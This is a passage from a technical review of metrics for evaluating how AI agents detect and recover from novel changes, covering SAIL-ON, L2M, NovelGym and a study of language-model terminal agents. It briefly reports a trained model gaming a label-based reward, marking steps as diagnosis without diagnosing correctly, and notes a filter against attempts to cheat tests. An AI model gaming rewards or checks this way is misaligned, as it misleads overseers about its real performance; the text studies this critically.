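PTI can also be high because the agent was already better than the baseline before the novelty. Suppose the agent wins 90% of normal games and the baseline wins 60%, and the novelty halves both rates. The agent's PTI is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30), or 0.60. An evaluator can check for this by calculating the same share on the normal games. Here it is also 0.60, so the novelty has not changed the agent's relative advantage.

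Pinto and colleagues averaged the scores of three competition agents to get a baseline because none was clearly the best at Angry Birds, but an average is easier to beat than the best agent in it. If the three scored 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 after a novelty, the baseline would be 0.4, and a copy of the best agent would have a PTI of 0.64 without adapting.

NRP does not depend on how well the baseline performs under the novelty, but hazards tend to lower NRP and bonuses tend to raise it, whether or not the agent adapts. Pinto and colleagues therefore recommend comparing NRP only between agents that faced the same novelty.

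### Recovery in Angry Birds

Pinto and colleagues report the following recovery scores for selected pairs of agents and novelties. All three scores are shares, where 0.50 is break-even, and the windows cover the first and last ten of the 100 novel levels. The last column is an estimate of how much of its normal score the baseline kept. The estimate comes from converting NRP and ANRP to ratios and dividing one by the other, and it assumes that the agent's final score was close to its overall score.

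| Agent and novelty | Type | NRP | ANRP | DNRP | Baseline's score after the change, as a share of its normal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, novelty 2 | Bonus | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 | About 110% |
| B, novelty 2 | Bonus | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 | About 110% |
| B, novelty 14 | Bonus | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.49 | About 50% |
| A, novelty 4 | Bonus | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 | About 100% |
| B, novelty 1 | Neutral | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | About 100% |
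| B, novelty 18 | Neutral | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.49 | About 50% |
| A, novelty 15 | Hazard | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Unknown |
| B, novelty 15 | Hazard | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.50 | About 5% |

On novelty 2, both Agent A and the baseline scored higher after the change, even though the baseline cannot adapt. Agent A finished slightly behind the baseline, so its NRP of 0.52, which looks like a full recovery, may not show that it adapted.

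Novelty 14 is also a bonus, but the baseline lost about half its score. The label describes what the best agents could achieve, so a bonus can still be a serious problem for an agent that carries on as before. Agent B almost reached the baseline's normal score and scored nearly twice as much as the baseline did after the novelty. This is much better evidence of coping with a novelty than the higher NRPs on novelty 2.

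Agent B's ANRP of 0.74 on novelty 15 is the highest in the table, but its score was only about 14% of the baseline's normal score. The ANRP is high because the baseline almost completely failed on this novelty, and Agent B did nearly three times as well. A user who needed the agent to keep working would care more about the 14% than the ANRP.

Agent B's DNRP of 0.50 on novelty 15 shows that it did no better in the last ten levels than in the first ten, even though it took an average of eight levels to detect the change. If detection had triggered adaptation, Agent B should have done worse in the first ten levels than in the last ten. Pinto and colleagues conclude from the ANRP that Agent B adapted, but more likely the novelty did less damage to its usual way of playing than to the baseline's.

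Agent A improved on novelty 4. Its DNRP of 0.53 means its final score was about 13% above its initial one, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. The agent finished level with the baseline, so it had probably started below it. Some of the improvement could come from ordinary practice, and control trials would be needed to tell.

### Scores at or below zero

Ratios and shares make sense only if zero means no performance. Adding 1 to every score in the worked example leaves the gaps between the agents unchanged, but OPTI falls from 0.60 to 1.60 ÷ (1.60 + 1.40) = 0.53, and ONRP rises from 0.75 to 0.89. A game that gave every player some points for taking part would therefore make PTI less sensitive and inflate NRP.

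Negative scores can reverse the ranking. Suppose an agent loses $10 per game after the change and the baseline loses $30. The agent did better, but its PTI is −10 ÷ −40, or 0.25. If the agent wins $10 and the baseline loses $10, the denominator is zero and PTI is undefined.

Even when scores can't be negative, zeros cause problems in short windows. A baseline that passes 20% of novel levels has an 11% chance of failing ten in a row. If it does, an agent that passes just one level in that trial has an APTI of 1.00. Pinto and colleagues set ANRP and DNRP to zero whenever the agent's final score is zero, even if the baseline's is zero too. An agent that ties with the baseline at zero therefore gets the worst possible result, although a tie at any other score gives 0.50.

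Another DARPA program had the same difficulty. Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M), which began in 2018, developed systems that learn a series of tasks while retaining earlier ones. Baker, New and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, describe how the program's evaluators first compared performance before and after learning as a plain ratio, on the assumption that scores near zero would be rare. They weren't, so the evaluators added an alternative:

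contrast = (*a* − *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the two scores. Unlike the ratio, the contrast has a value when only *b* is zero. But it is PTI rescaled (2 × PTI − 1), so it still fails if both scores are zero or if some are negative. Baker and colleagues also found it harder to interpret and reported the plain ratios.

They also moved the range of scores away from zero before calculating the ratios. This prevents division by zero, but it distorts the ratios, just as adding points to every score does. The distortion is small if the added amount is small relative to the scores. With win rates of 60 and 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, adding 1 changes PTI only from 0.600 to 0.598.

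Another solution is to work with differences. The evaluator divides the agent's lead over the baseline by the amount the baseline lost:

share of loss avoided = (agent's post-novelty score − baseline's post-novelty score) ÷ (baseline's normal score − baseline's post-novelty score)

In the worked example, this measure is 0% in the first window, 50% overall and 80% in the last window. Adding a constant to every score does not change it. The measure is unreliable when the novelty hardly affects the baseline, because the denominator is then close to zero. There is little loss to recover from in that case, so the evaluator can report the scores instead.

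### Equal averages, opposite curves

An overall average doesn't show whether an agent was getting better or worse. An agent that struggles for 50 levels after the change and then recovers completely can have the same average as one that copes well for 50 levels and then declines, perhaps because it keeps retraining on unhelpful data.

| | Improving agent | Declining agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on novel levels 1–50 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
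| Pass rate on novel levels 51–100 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| ONRP | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| OPTI | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Area under the success curve | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cumulative shortfall after 100 levels | 20 | 20 |
| Cumulative shortfall after 50 levels | 20 | 0 |
| INRP | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| APTI | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| DNRP | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Cumulative shortfall is the total gap between the agent's performance and a reference level, here the baseline's normal pass rate. Each agent passed 20 fewer levels than it would have at that rate. The total is a good measure of harm if every failure is equally harmful, but like the average, it doesn't show when the failures happened. To see that, the evaluator needs to plot the running total level by level. The improving agent's shortfall grows at first and then stops, while the declining agent's starts to grow halfway through.

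Gamage and colleagues introduced the area under the success curve (AUS) in NovPhy to measure how quickly an agent adapts. But their formula gives the average pass rate over all novel tasks, so the two agents also get the same AUS. AUS shows the speed of adaptation only in combination with their other measure, asymptotic performance (AP), which is the pass rate on the final tasks.

In the agent experiments, AUS is the average pass rate over all 40 novel tasks and AP is the average over the last 20, so the average for the first 20 is 2 × AUS − AP. Gamage and colleagues tested DQN Adapt, a reinforcement learning agent with an added component for handling novelty. When they added a fan that blew objects off course, the agent had an AUS of 0.62 and an AP of 0.73, which means its pass rate rose from about 0.51 in the first half to 0.73 in the second. With the objects novelty, which only recoloured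 a block or pig, its AUS was 0.81 and its AP was 0.79. Its pass rate was already about 0.83 in the first half, so it had no lost performance to recover.

AP and AUS values from trials of different lengths are not comparable. When the novelty gave wooden balls magnetic properties, DQN Adapt had an AP of 0.75 and the human players had 0.69, but the humans' AP covers their third and fourth novel tasks, while the agent's covers its 21st to 40th. Gamage and colleagues note that the agent had not reached the human level in the number of tasks the humans had.

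The published formula for AP adds up one task too many. Applied as written, it would give a perfect agent a score of 1.05 with a window of 20 tasks and 1.50 with the two-task window used for humans.

Initial and final scores alone can also fail to show when an agent improves. Suppose two agents both start at 0.40 and reach 0.80, but one improves after 15 novel levels and the other after 85. With windows of ten levels, they have identical INRP, APTI and DNRP, but the overall score, ONRP, is 0.93 for the faster agent and 0.58 for the slower one. It is best to plot the average score at each instance, but an evaluator who can publish only a few numbers should include initial, final and overall scores.

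### Time to regain a set level

A more direct measure of speed is the number of instances an agent needs to return to a performance target, such as 90% of the baseline's normal performance. In the previous example, the improving agent needs 50 levels. The declining agent was above the target from the start, so its recovery time would be zero even though it later failed. The evaluator should therefore require the agent to stay at or above the target for a minimum period or until the end of the trial.

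Random variation can make an agent appear to recover when it hasn't improved. Suppose an agent's chance of passing each level stays at 50%, and the evaluator counts it as recovered once it passes at least seven levels in a block of ten. The agent has a 17% chance of reaching that target in any one block, and an 85% chance of reaching it at least once in ten blocks. With blocks of 50 levels and the same 70% target, the chance falls to about 0.3% per block, but the evaluator can't register any recovery before level 50. Averaging across many trials before looking for the recovery makes false recoveries less likely, though the averaged curve may rise gradually even if each agent improves suddenly.

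Some agents never return to the target level. Leaving them out would create the same bias as leaving missed novelties out of the detection delay, and a restricted mean or a survival estimate works here too. The target also has to be achievable. If a hazard limits every agent to half the normal score, no agent can return to 90% of the normal score.

L2M's evaluators tried a metric based on recovery time, called Performance Recovery, but abandoned it. Baker and colleagues describe how it counted the learning experiences a system needed to return to its earlier performance after a drop. The evaluators then fitted a line to these recovery times over the system's lifetime. A falling line would mean that the system recovered faster as it gained experience. SAIL-ON could not have measured this improvement, because its agents returned to their original state after each trial.

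The metric failed because it needed scenarios with many repetitions of each task, and some systems never returned to their earlier level. Scores also varied so much that the evaluators struggled to tell when a system had recovered, or which earlier score to compare it with. Fitting a line to the recovery times made the noise worse. For example, recovery times of 20, 10 and 30 experiences give a slope of +5, which suggests that the system is getting slower to recover. If the last time were 10 instead of 30, the slope would be −5. Baker and colleagues advise against metrics that assume an idealised learning curve, and recommend special caution with those that measure a change in a change.

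### Speed, final level and efficiency in NovelGym

Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *NovelGym*, measure recovery in a grid world based on Minecraft, where the agent gathers materials and crafts a pogo stick. They use five measures:

- the success rate before the novelty;
- novelty impact, the immediate drop in that rate;
- time to adapt, which is how long the agent takes to meet a convergence criterion (a rule for deciding that learning has levelled off);
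- the success rate once it meets the criterion;
- post-adaptation efficiency, the change in how long the agent takes to complete the task.

The results below are averages over ten runs for two of their four agents. Both agents succeeded every time before the novelty. RapidLearn follows a plan and uses reinforcement learning only when one of the plan's actions fails. Transfer RL uses reinforcement learning throughout and continues from what it learned before the novelty.

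| Novelty | Agent | Drop in success rate | Time to adapt | Final success rate | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees need an axe | RapidLearn | 0.69 | 68,160 | 1.00 | 117 |
| Trees need an axe | Transfer RL | 1.00 | 114,240 | 0.97 | 63 |
| Fences around the trees | RapidLearn | 0.41 | 66,400 | 0.95 | 169 |
| Fences around the trees | Transfer RL | 1.00 | 701,760 | 0.92 | 91 |
| Crafting table on fire | RapidLearn | 1.00 | 252,000 | 0.95 | 143 |
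| Crafting table on fire | Transfer RL | 1.00 | 127,200 | 0.96 | 103 |

The agents' final success rates differ little, partly because training stopped when an agent met the convergence criterion. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that some agents might have reached perfect scores with more training. The agents differ much more in how long they took to adapt. With the fences, Transfer RL needed more than ten times as long as RapidLearn to reach a similar success rate.

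Transfer RL adapted to the burning table in about half the time the planning agents took, although Goel and colleagues write that the planning agents adapted faster on every novelty. Transfer RL was also more efficient after adapting, adding less time to each task than RapidLearn did on all three novelties. An evaluator who reported only the speed of adaptation would miss this difference in efficiency.

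The published formula for the efficiency measure subtracts the time after the novelty from the time before it, so a positive value should mean that the agent became faster. But the results table marks lower values as better, and its positive values come from novelties that add steps to the task. The table must therefore use the opposite sign, with positive values for agents that became slower.

Efficiency is the only one of the five measures that can show whether an agent exploited an opportunity. In another test, Goel and colleagues added a chest containing everything the agent needed. The success rate was already 100%, so it could not rise. Transfer RL cut its average time per task by only about 3.5, with a standard deviation of 3.1, so it gained little from the chest. Its success rate never fell far enough to require recovery, so it trained for a fixed number of episodes, and its "time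 to adapt" of 24,000 reflects that training rather than a recovery time.

### Comparing the agent with a specialist

SAIL-ON's baseline is an agent that doesn't adapt. L2M instead compared the system with an expert trained on a single task, with a similar amount of experience on it. Baker and colleagues divide the system's performance by the expert's to get Relative Performance, which they consider their most robust measure. The expert's performance is a rough upper bound on what the system could have achieved.

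In a novelty evaluation, the equivalent would be an agent trained from the start on the changed world. Suppose such a specialist scored 0.75 in the worked example. The novelty-aware agent's final score of 0.72 would be 96% of that, so it would have almost nothing left to learn. If the specialist scored 0.95, the figure would be 76%. SAIL-ON's scores would be the same in both cases. The comparison requires extra training, and a badly trained specialist would make the recovery look more complete than it is. But it helps the evaluator distinguish an incomplete recovery from a harder task.

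L2M also measured learning speed with a Sample Efficiency metric, which combines the level at which performance stops improving with the amount of experience needed to reach it, again relative to the expert. One system that played the strategy game StarCraft 2 had an average Relative Performance of 0.91 and an average Sample Efficiency of 5.9, where 1 means equal to the expert. It learned much more efficiently than the expert but performed slightly worse. Baker and colleagues expected the two metrics to be strongly correlated across systems, but the correlation was only 0.36. The evaluators also had difficulty deciding when a noisy learning curve had stopped rising, so the Sample Efficiency figures are less certain than the Relative Performance ones.

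A third L2M metric, forward transfer, compares a system's performance on a task it has not yet trained on, before and after it learns a different task. META-KFO, an image classifier designed to learn new tasks quickly, had a forward transfer of exactly 1.00, meaning no change, because it could not begin to adapt until it had data from the new task. Its Sample Efficiency was 3.40, compared with 1.61 for the classifier that Baker and colleagues tested alongside it. Learning quickly would do little to improve such an agent's INRP or IPTI if the first window ended before it had seen enough of the novelty to learn from.

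## Finding out why an agent recovered or failed

An agent may score badly after a change because it didn't notice the change, because it noticed something odd but misjudged the cause, or because it knew the cause and still responded badly. Each fault needs a different repair, but evaluators can't identify the fault from recovery scores. They can identify it by giving the agent part of the missing information to see whether its score improves, or by following what it did step by step.

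### Telling the agent when the novelty begins

In its 2019 call for proposals, DARPA asked for separate metrics for identifying a novelty and responding to it. Applicants had to state whether their system needed to know that a change had occurred, or what level of change to expect. DARPA SAIL-ON's scoring documentation accordingly lists two test conditions: system detection, in which the agent has to find the novelty itself, and given detection, in which the evaluator tells it where the novelty begins.

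What the agent is told under given detection depends on the domain. For images and videos, the DARPA SAIL-ON protocol gives the agent the identifier of the first novel item. The protocol lists this step before the first batch of data, so the agent apparently knows the switch point in advance. In CartPole, according to *CartPole Domain*, the software sends an indicator with each set of sensor readings. The indicator is "true" in a novel episode, "false" in a normal one and "null" if the evaluator is withholding the answer, so the agent learns of the switch only when it happens. The agent isn't told what has changed in either case.

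Suppose an agent scores 80% on normal instances. After the change, it scores 50% when it must detect the novelty itself (system detection) and 70% when it is told exactly when the change happened (given detection). Of the 30 points it lost under system detection, 20 came from missing the novelty or detecting it late. It loses the other 10 under given detection too, so they must come from poor diagnosis, poor adaptation or a harder task.

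If the two scores are about equal, the agent may have detected the novelty promptly without help, been unaffected by it, or been unable to use the information. The evaluator can tell these cases apart from the detection rate and the scores themselves. If the agent rarely detects the novelty but scores well in both conditions, it didn't need to detect it. If it scores badly in both, better detection alone won't help. Telling the agent about the novelty can even lower its score, for example if it starts retraining in response to a harmless change.

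The comparison is harder to interpret in perceptual domains, where the agent gets feedback only after it declares novelty, with a budget of 10% according to DARPA SAIL-ON. Under given detection, the agent is told when novelty begins and can declare it at once, so part of its advantage comes from earlier feedback. Starting feedback at the same instance in both conditions would remove this effect.

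### Giving hints about what changed

WSU's software for CartPole and ViZDoom can also separate diagnosis from adaptation by repeating the given-detection trials with increasingly detailed hints. The table below shows the hints for a novelty that makes the cart heavier, with made-up scores for an agent that scores 80% on normal episodes.

| Condition | What the agent learns | Score |
|---|---|---|
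| System detection | Nothing | 50% |
| Given detection, no hint | The episode is novel | 70% |
| Hint level 0 | The type of novelty: objects | 70% |
| Hint level 1 | Also the entity: cart | 71% |
| Hint level 2 | Also the attribute: mass | 76% |
| Hint level 3 | Also the direction of change: increase | 77% |

The hints add 7 points, most of them when the agent learns that the mass has changed. This suggests that diagnosis was part of its problem. The 3 points it still loses could reflect poor adaptation or a harder task, but some could still come from poor diagnosis, because even the fullest hint leaves out how much heavier the cart is.

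With eight novelties, three difficulty levels and 30 trials per combination, running all six conditions takes 4,320 trials, compared with 720 for system detection alone. An evaluator with less time could run just three conditions: system detection, given detection without a hint, and given detection with the fullest hint.

### Recovery without detection

Holder and colleagues report that how well agents reacted to novelty in SAIL-ON did not directly depend on how accurately they detected it. Agents could cope through resilience as well as adaptation, and effort spent looking for novelty left fewer resources for responding to it.

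The Monopoly results of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues fit this finding. Their agent won 76% of games before the novelties. It correctly detected 32% of the "hard" representation novelties and won 82% of games with them. It detected 48% of the "hard" class novelties but won 29% of those games. Across all nine combinations of type and difficulty, the correlation between detection rate and win rate is about 0.17. This is weak evidence about cause, because some novelties do much more damage than others. A better test would compare trials where the agent detected a novelty with trials where it missed the same one.

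For each trial, the evaluator can record both whether the agent detected the novelty and whether it performed well by the end:

| | Performed well by the end | Performed badly by the end |
|---|---|---|
| **Detected the novelty** | The agent probably adapted, unless its score never fell | Diagnosis or adaptation failed, or the novelty limits every agent |
| **Did not detect it** | The agent was robust, the novelty was harmless, or the agent adapted without declaring novelty | The agent missed the novelty, and may also be unable to adapt to it |

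The evaluator should count trials with an early false alarm separately rather than assume the agent missed the real change, because an agent that declared novelty too soon may still have noticed the change later.

Averages can't replace this table because they don't show whether the agent performed well in the same trials where it detected the novelty. Suppose an agent detects the novelty in 50 of 100 trials and performs well in 50. The averages would be identical whether those are the same 50 trials or the agent performs well only when it fails to detect the novelty.

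A robust agent keeps its score when the novelty arrives, while an adaptive agent's score usually drops and then rises. The score just after the change helps to tell them apart, but an agent that learns continuously may adapt before the drop becomes visible. The evaluator can check by repeating the trials with the agent's learning switched off from the moment of the change. If the agent still performs well, it is robust to that novelty, but if its score falls, it had been adapting, whether or not it declared novelty.

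### Scoring characterisation

In SAIL-ON's final phase, agents also had to describe each novelty in a language based on the novelty hierarchy. In the CartPole version, the agent does this after every episode by giving a probability for each level from 0 (no novelty) to 8. It can also add an entity, an attribute and a direction of change from fixed lists. For the heavier cart, a perfect answer would put all the probability on level 1 and add "cart", "mass" and "increase". *CartPole Domain* requires only the level probabilities and counts any missing level as zero.

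The page specifies the form of the answer but not how to score it. A simple method would be to score the probability assigned to the correct level and, separately, the share of the other fields that match. This needs care because two descriptions can be equally reasonable. For example, one of the sample novelties makes the flying objects immovable, and the hints for that level list both a decrease in speed and an increase in mass. An evaluator who accepted only one of these would mark down a reasonable diagnosis.

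Another method, for images and videos, is to ask the agent to sort unfamiliar items into new classes. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Continuous Open-set Novelty Detection, Discovery, Adaptation (CONDDA)* describes a protocol for this, but DARPA's evaluations used a different one, which has only one "unknown" class. An agent can do well on that protocol without telling two new classes apart.

The military scenario infers characterisation from the result of the mission. Chadwick and colleagues give the agent controlling the fighter jet one of three scores:

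| Result | Score | What Chadwick and colleagues infer |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to destroy the target and loses aircraft, or runs out of time | 0 | It did not accurately detect or characterise the novelty |
| Aborts without losing an aircraft | 0.5 | It detected the novelty and understood enough to justify aborting |
| Destroys the target without losing an aircraft | 1 | It detected and successfully characterised the novelty |

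The score makes sense as a measure of mission success, but it is doubtful evidence of what the agent noticed or understood. A jet that always stays far from missile launchers might win without noticing that their range has increased. An agent that aborts every mission would score 0.5 without understanding anything, and one that correctly identified the longer range could still be too slow to escape. To check whether an abort was justified, the evaluator needs to know how often the agent aborts normal missions.

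The scoring also rewards a certain attitude to risk. If an agent has a 40% chance of winning and will lose the jet if it fails, attacking has an expected score of 0.4, so it does better to abort. At 60% it does better to attack. A commander who valued the aircraft more than the target would want a higher chance of winning before attacking. The scheme also has no row for an agent that destroys the target but loses the jet. Chadwick and colleagues planned to add the usual detection and recovery metrics, which would at least measure detection directly.

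### Why characterisation may not have helped

Holder and colleagues report that characterisation of the novelty "did not significantly enhance" the agents' ability to adapt. This is surprising because they also expect such a description to help an agent choose how to respond.

The agreed language may have been too coarse. "Cart, mass, increase" omits how much later the cart will respond to a push, which the agent needs to know to balance the pole. A wrong description can also lead to the right response. An agent that blamed extra friction, for example, would still learn that the cart had become sluggish. Some agents may have adapted by updating an internal model directly from new data and produced the description only for the evaluator. Robust agents had little to gain from any description.

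A diagnosis may also come too late to help, for example if an agent needs 30 episodes to identify a novelty but only 20 to adapt by trial and error. Giving the agent the correct hint from the start would test whether timing is the problem. If the hint doesn't help, the agent either doesn't need the information or can't use it.

### Breaking an assumption behind a successful run

*When Successful Strategies Fail*, by Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, examines diagnosis more closely in language models that use a command line. Each task has a normal version and a changed version, with the same instructions and test of success. For example, an agent may succeed in the normal version by saving a file to a folder that is read-only in the changed version.

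A random change would often leave the agent's method working or make the task impossible. Singh and colleagues therefore built Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection (AGNI), a pipeline in which the language model GPT-5.5 creates and checks the changes:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the normal task eight times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. From these attempts and a reference solution, GPT-5.5 lists assumptions that the instructions don't guarantee. They concern what the agent will observe, which tools it can use, what the system permits and how the system behaves.
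3. GPT-5.5 proposes changes that break one of these assumptions, then builds the changed environment and an adapted solution.
4. AGNI runs both solutions in the changed environment. The adapted one must succeed and the original one must fail.
5. GPT-5.5 makes eight new attempts without being told of the change. At least one must succeed, every success must show adaptation, and no attempt may try to cheat the test.

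The final test sets contain 345 pairs of tasks from three collections: 140 in ET-eval, 118 in TB-Lite and 87 in TB-2. A GPT-5.5 judge rated 72% of the changes at least 4 out of 5 for how plausibly they could occur in practice.

These checks are good evidence that the tasks are solvable, but AGNI discards changes that leave the reference solution working, so its results overstate the damage an average software change would do. The changes also target GPT-5.5's assumptions, although other models usually encountered the changes too. In each test set, at least 90.7% of every model's runs on the changed tasks touched the altered component.

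This design also differs from a SAIL-ON trial in that the agent attempts each task separately, without first working through a series of normal instances. There is no switch point from which to measure delay or false alarms, so the evaluator compares success rates on the two versions instead.

### The cost of not knowing what changed

Singh and colleagues also test a disclosed version, in which the instructions state the change but don't explain how to deal with it. They use three measures:

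adaptation gap = normal success rate − changed success rate

disclosure gain = disclosed success rate − changed success rate

recovery fraction = disclosure gain ÷ adaptation gap

If a model solves 90% of normal tasks, 60% of changed tasks and 81% of changed tasks when the change is disclosed, its adaptation gap is 30 points, its disclosure gain is 21 points and its recovery fraction is 70%. The model still loses the other 9 points when it knows about the change.

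The seven models each made five attempts at every task. The success rates below are percentages, and the gaps are in percentage points:

| Model | ET-eval, normal | ET-eval, changed | ET-eval gap | TB-Lite gap | TB-2 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 22.5 | 21.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 32.6 | 25.5 | 29.3 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 18.0 | 25.3 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 15.1 | 20.8 | 12.0 |
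| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 49.2 | 35.1 | 14.7 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 36.4 | 31.7 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 40.9 | 22.1 | 14.3 |
| Average | 84.1 | 53.4 | 30.7 | 26.0 | 16.5 |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks, and a model's score on the normal tasks didn't reliably predict how much worse. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5 points on the normal ET-eval tasks but trailed it by 12 on the changed ones. Developers have since released stronger models than any of these seven, so the scores don't show what the best current agents can do.

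A model can have a small gap because its success rate was low to begin with. On TB-2, Mistral-Large-3 fell from 21.1% to 6.9%, and GPT-5.4-mini fell from 75.9% to 46.6%. Mistral-Large-3's gap was about half as large, but it lost about two-thirds of its successes, while GPT-5.4-mini lost less than two-fifths.

More reasoning helped some models. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success on changed ET-eval tasks from 41.5% to 61.9% and cut its gap from 44.0 to 32.6 points. Kimi-2.6 did best on these tasks at medium effort and scored about 4 points lower at high effort.

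On ET-eval, disclosure recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% depending on the model. The models could therefore handle many of the changes once they knew about them. But disclosure does more than SAIL-ON's given detection, because the agent also learns what has changed and can plan around it from the start. It is closer to giving the fullest hint in CartPole. To separate detection from diagnosis, an evaluator could add a version that tells the agent only that something in the environment is unusual.

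### Where the runs went wrong

To find out where undisclosed runs failed, Singh and colleagues had a GPT-5.5 judge label each step. The agent "recognises" the change when it treats the evidence as unexpected, "diagnoses" it when it identifies the cause well enough to guide a fix, and "revises" its strategy only when a new method gets past the obstacle.

Three of their examples illustrate the different failures:

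- **Noticing:** GPT-5.5 had to build a login service. A hidden setting stopped the finished program from starting, but the program still built without an error. The agent checked that the file existed and never launched it, so it saw no sign of the problem.
- **Diagnosis:** GPT-5.4-mini had to create an archive, but a setting added a folder name to every file in it. The agent saw that the names were wrong, repeated the same command without finding the setting, and gave up.
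- **Adaptation:** Kimi-2.6 had to restore an updated biography on a website. The version-control program Git automatically reused an old decision to keep the previous text. The agent recognised this but accepted Git's report that the conflict was resolved, and saved the old biography.

The published rates for GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 on ET-eval show where each model tended to stop. The calculation below assumes that every run goes through the stages in order. This is only approximately true, since agents sometimes found a working method without diagnosing the cause.

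| Furthest stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the change | 19.4% | 20.0% |
| Recognised it but did not diagnose it | 2.1% | 24.7% |
| Diagnosed it but did not revise successfully | 1.0% | 8.2% |
| Revised successfully | 77.5% | 47.1% |

Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.5 recognised the change about equally often, so the difference between them arose later. Singh and colleagues emphasise diagnosis and revision, which fits Grok-4.20. But GPT-5.5 failed about 25% of the changed tasks and did not recognise the change in about 19% of runs, so its main remaining problem was probably noticing the change. Better checking of finished work might help it more than better diagnosis.

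Weaker models were also more likely to repeat a method that had failed. Grok-4.20 did so at least once in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. But Grok-4.20 ran without its reasoning mode and GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort, so these settings may explain part of the difference.

All seven models succeeded more often when they diagnosed the cause before revising their strategy. The success rate was 96% with a diagnosis and 68% without one for GPT-5.5, and 64% and 20% for Grok-4.20. Diagnosis may not have caused the success, because a change that is easy to diagnose may also be easy to fix. The judge also relied partly on each agent's written reasoning, so it could miss a diagnosis that an agent acted on but never stated.

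These results don't necessarily conflict with SAIL-ON's finding about characterisation. A terminal agent that identifies the setting that causes the wrong file names knows what to switch off, while a SAIL-ON agent that reported "cart, mass, increase" still had to work out how to balance the pole. AGNI also removes most cases in which an agent can succeed without responding to the change.

### Training agents to adapt

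Singh and colleagues then trained two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task, and ECHO, which also trains the model to predict the terminal's output. The table shows results for the 8B model on ET-eval, whose tasks did not appear in training. The last column is the changed success rate divided by the normal one.

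| Training | Normal | Changed | Gap | Share of normal success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| Normal tasks, GRPO | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| Normal tasks, ECHO | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| Normal and changed versions of different tasks, GRPO | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| Normal and changed versions of the same tasks, GRPO | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |
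| Same tasks, plus action labels, GRPO | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 59% |

Training on normal tasks with GRPO widened the gap between success on normal and changed tasks from 29.2 to 45.8 points. The gap grew because the model got better at normal tasks, while its success rate on changed tasks stayed the same fraction of its success rate on normal ones. Replacing half of the training tasks with changed ones more than doubled its success on changed tasks and barely affected its success on normal ones.

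The gains were much smaller on TB-Lite, where success on changed tasks rose from 2.7% to 4.1% or 5.0%, depending on the mix. AGNI produced the changes for both training and testing, so the model may have learned what kinds of change AGNI tends to make, even though the tasks were different. Testing the model on changes from an independent team would show how well the training prepares it for novelties that the training's designers did not anticipate.

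With action labels, the model must mark each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Adding this instruction to a model already trained on both versions of the tasks raised its success on changed tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%. Training with the labels from the start raised it to 37.9%.

Rewarding particular kinds of action worked less well. One scheme rewarded the model for trying new fixes after a failed command, if it had labelled a step as diagnosing or revising. The share of failures followed by such a label within two commands rose from 31.5% to 88.2%. But the share of commands that failed also rose from 17.0% to 41.2%, and success on changed tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%. The reward depended on labels and command patterns, not on whether the diagnosis was correct.

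## What published evaluations found

### DARPA's goals

SAIL-ON's agent teams worked towards numerical goals. In its 2019 call for proposals, DARPA offered an initial set of metrics and goals, and asked every applicant to state and justify a target and a more ambitious "stretch" goal for each metric. DARPA planned to use the mid-term evaluations to check whether the metrics were reasonable, and could then relax any goal that was too ambitious.

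DARPA wanted to see how an agent progressed as it met more novel examples, such as poker hands played after sevens became wild. At each point, evaluators would record whether the agent had correctly identified the change and how effective its actions were. Readers can therefore compare a published result with DARPA's goals only if it shows how these scores change as the agent meets more novel examples.

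OTACON's smart-home results show detection and recovery most clearly, because they include the detection delay and separate scores for the first and last novel days. The published Monopoly results give only averages over all the novel games. NovPhy plots performance task by task, but its rule-based agents came from an Angry Birds competition, so they had no SAIL-ON goals to meet. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) gives episode-by-episode results for HYDRA, a planning agent, but HYDRA's developers chose the novelties. All four evaluations compare the agent with a baseline, a competitor or human players rather than with DARPA's goals.

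### OTACON in the smart homes

Holder and colleagues report detection, delay, false alarms and recovery for all eight types in the novelty hierarchy. The evaluators at WSU built the novelty generator. A team from Rutgers University and the company Redpoll built OTACON and did not learn what the novelties were until after the evaluation. Both groups co-wrote the paper.

The agent labels each sensor reading with one of 11 activities, such as cooking or sleeping. The data come from four real homes, with synthetic readings added to fill the length of the trials. Each trial lasts 200 days, and the novelty begins between days 30 and 50. Each type of novelty has 90 trials, 30 at each of three levels of difficulty. Once OTACON declares novelty, it can get the correct labels for up to half of the readings.

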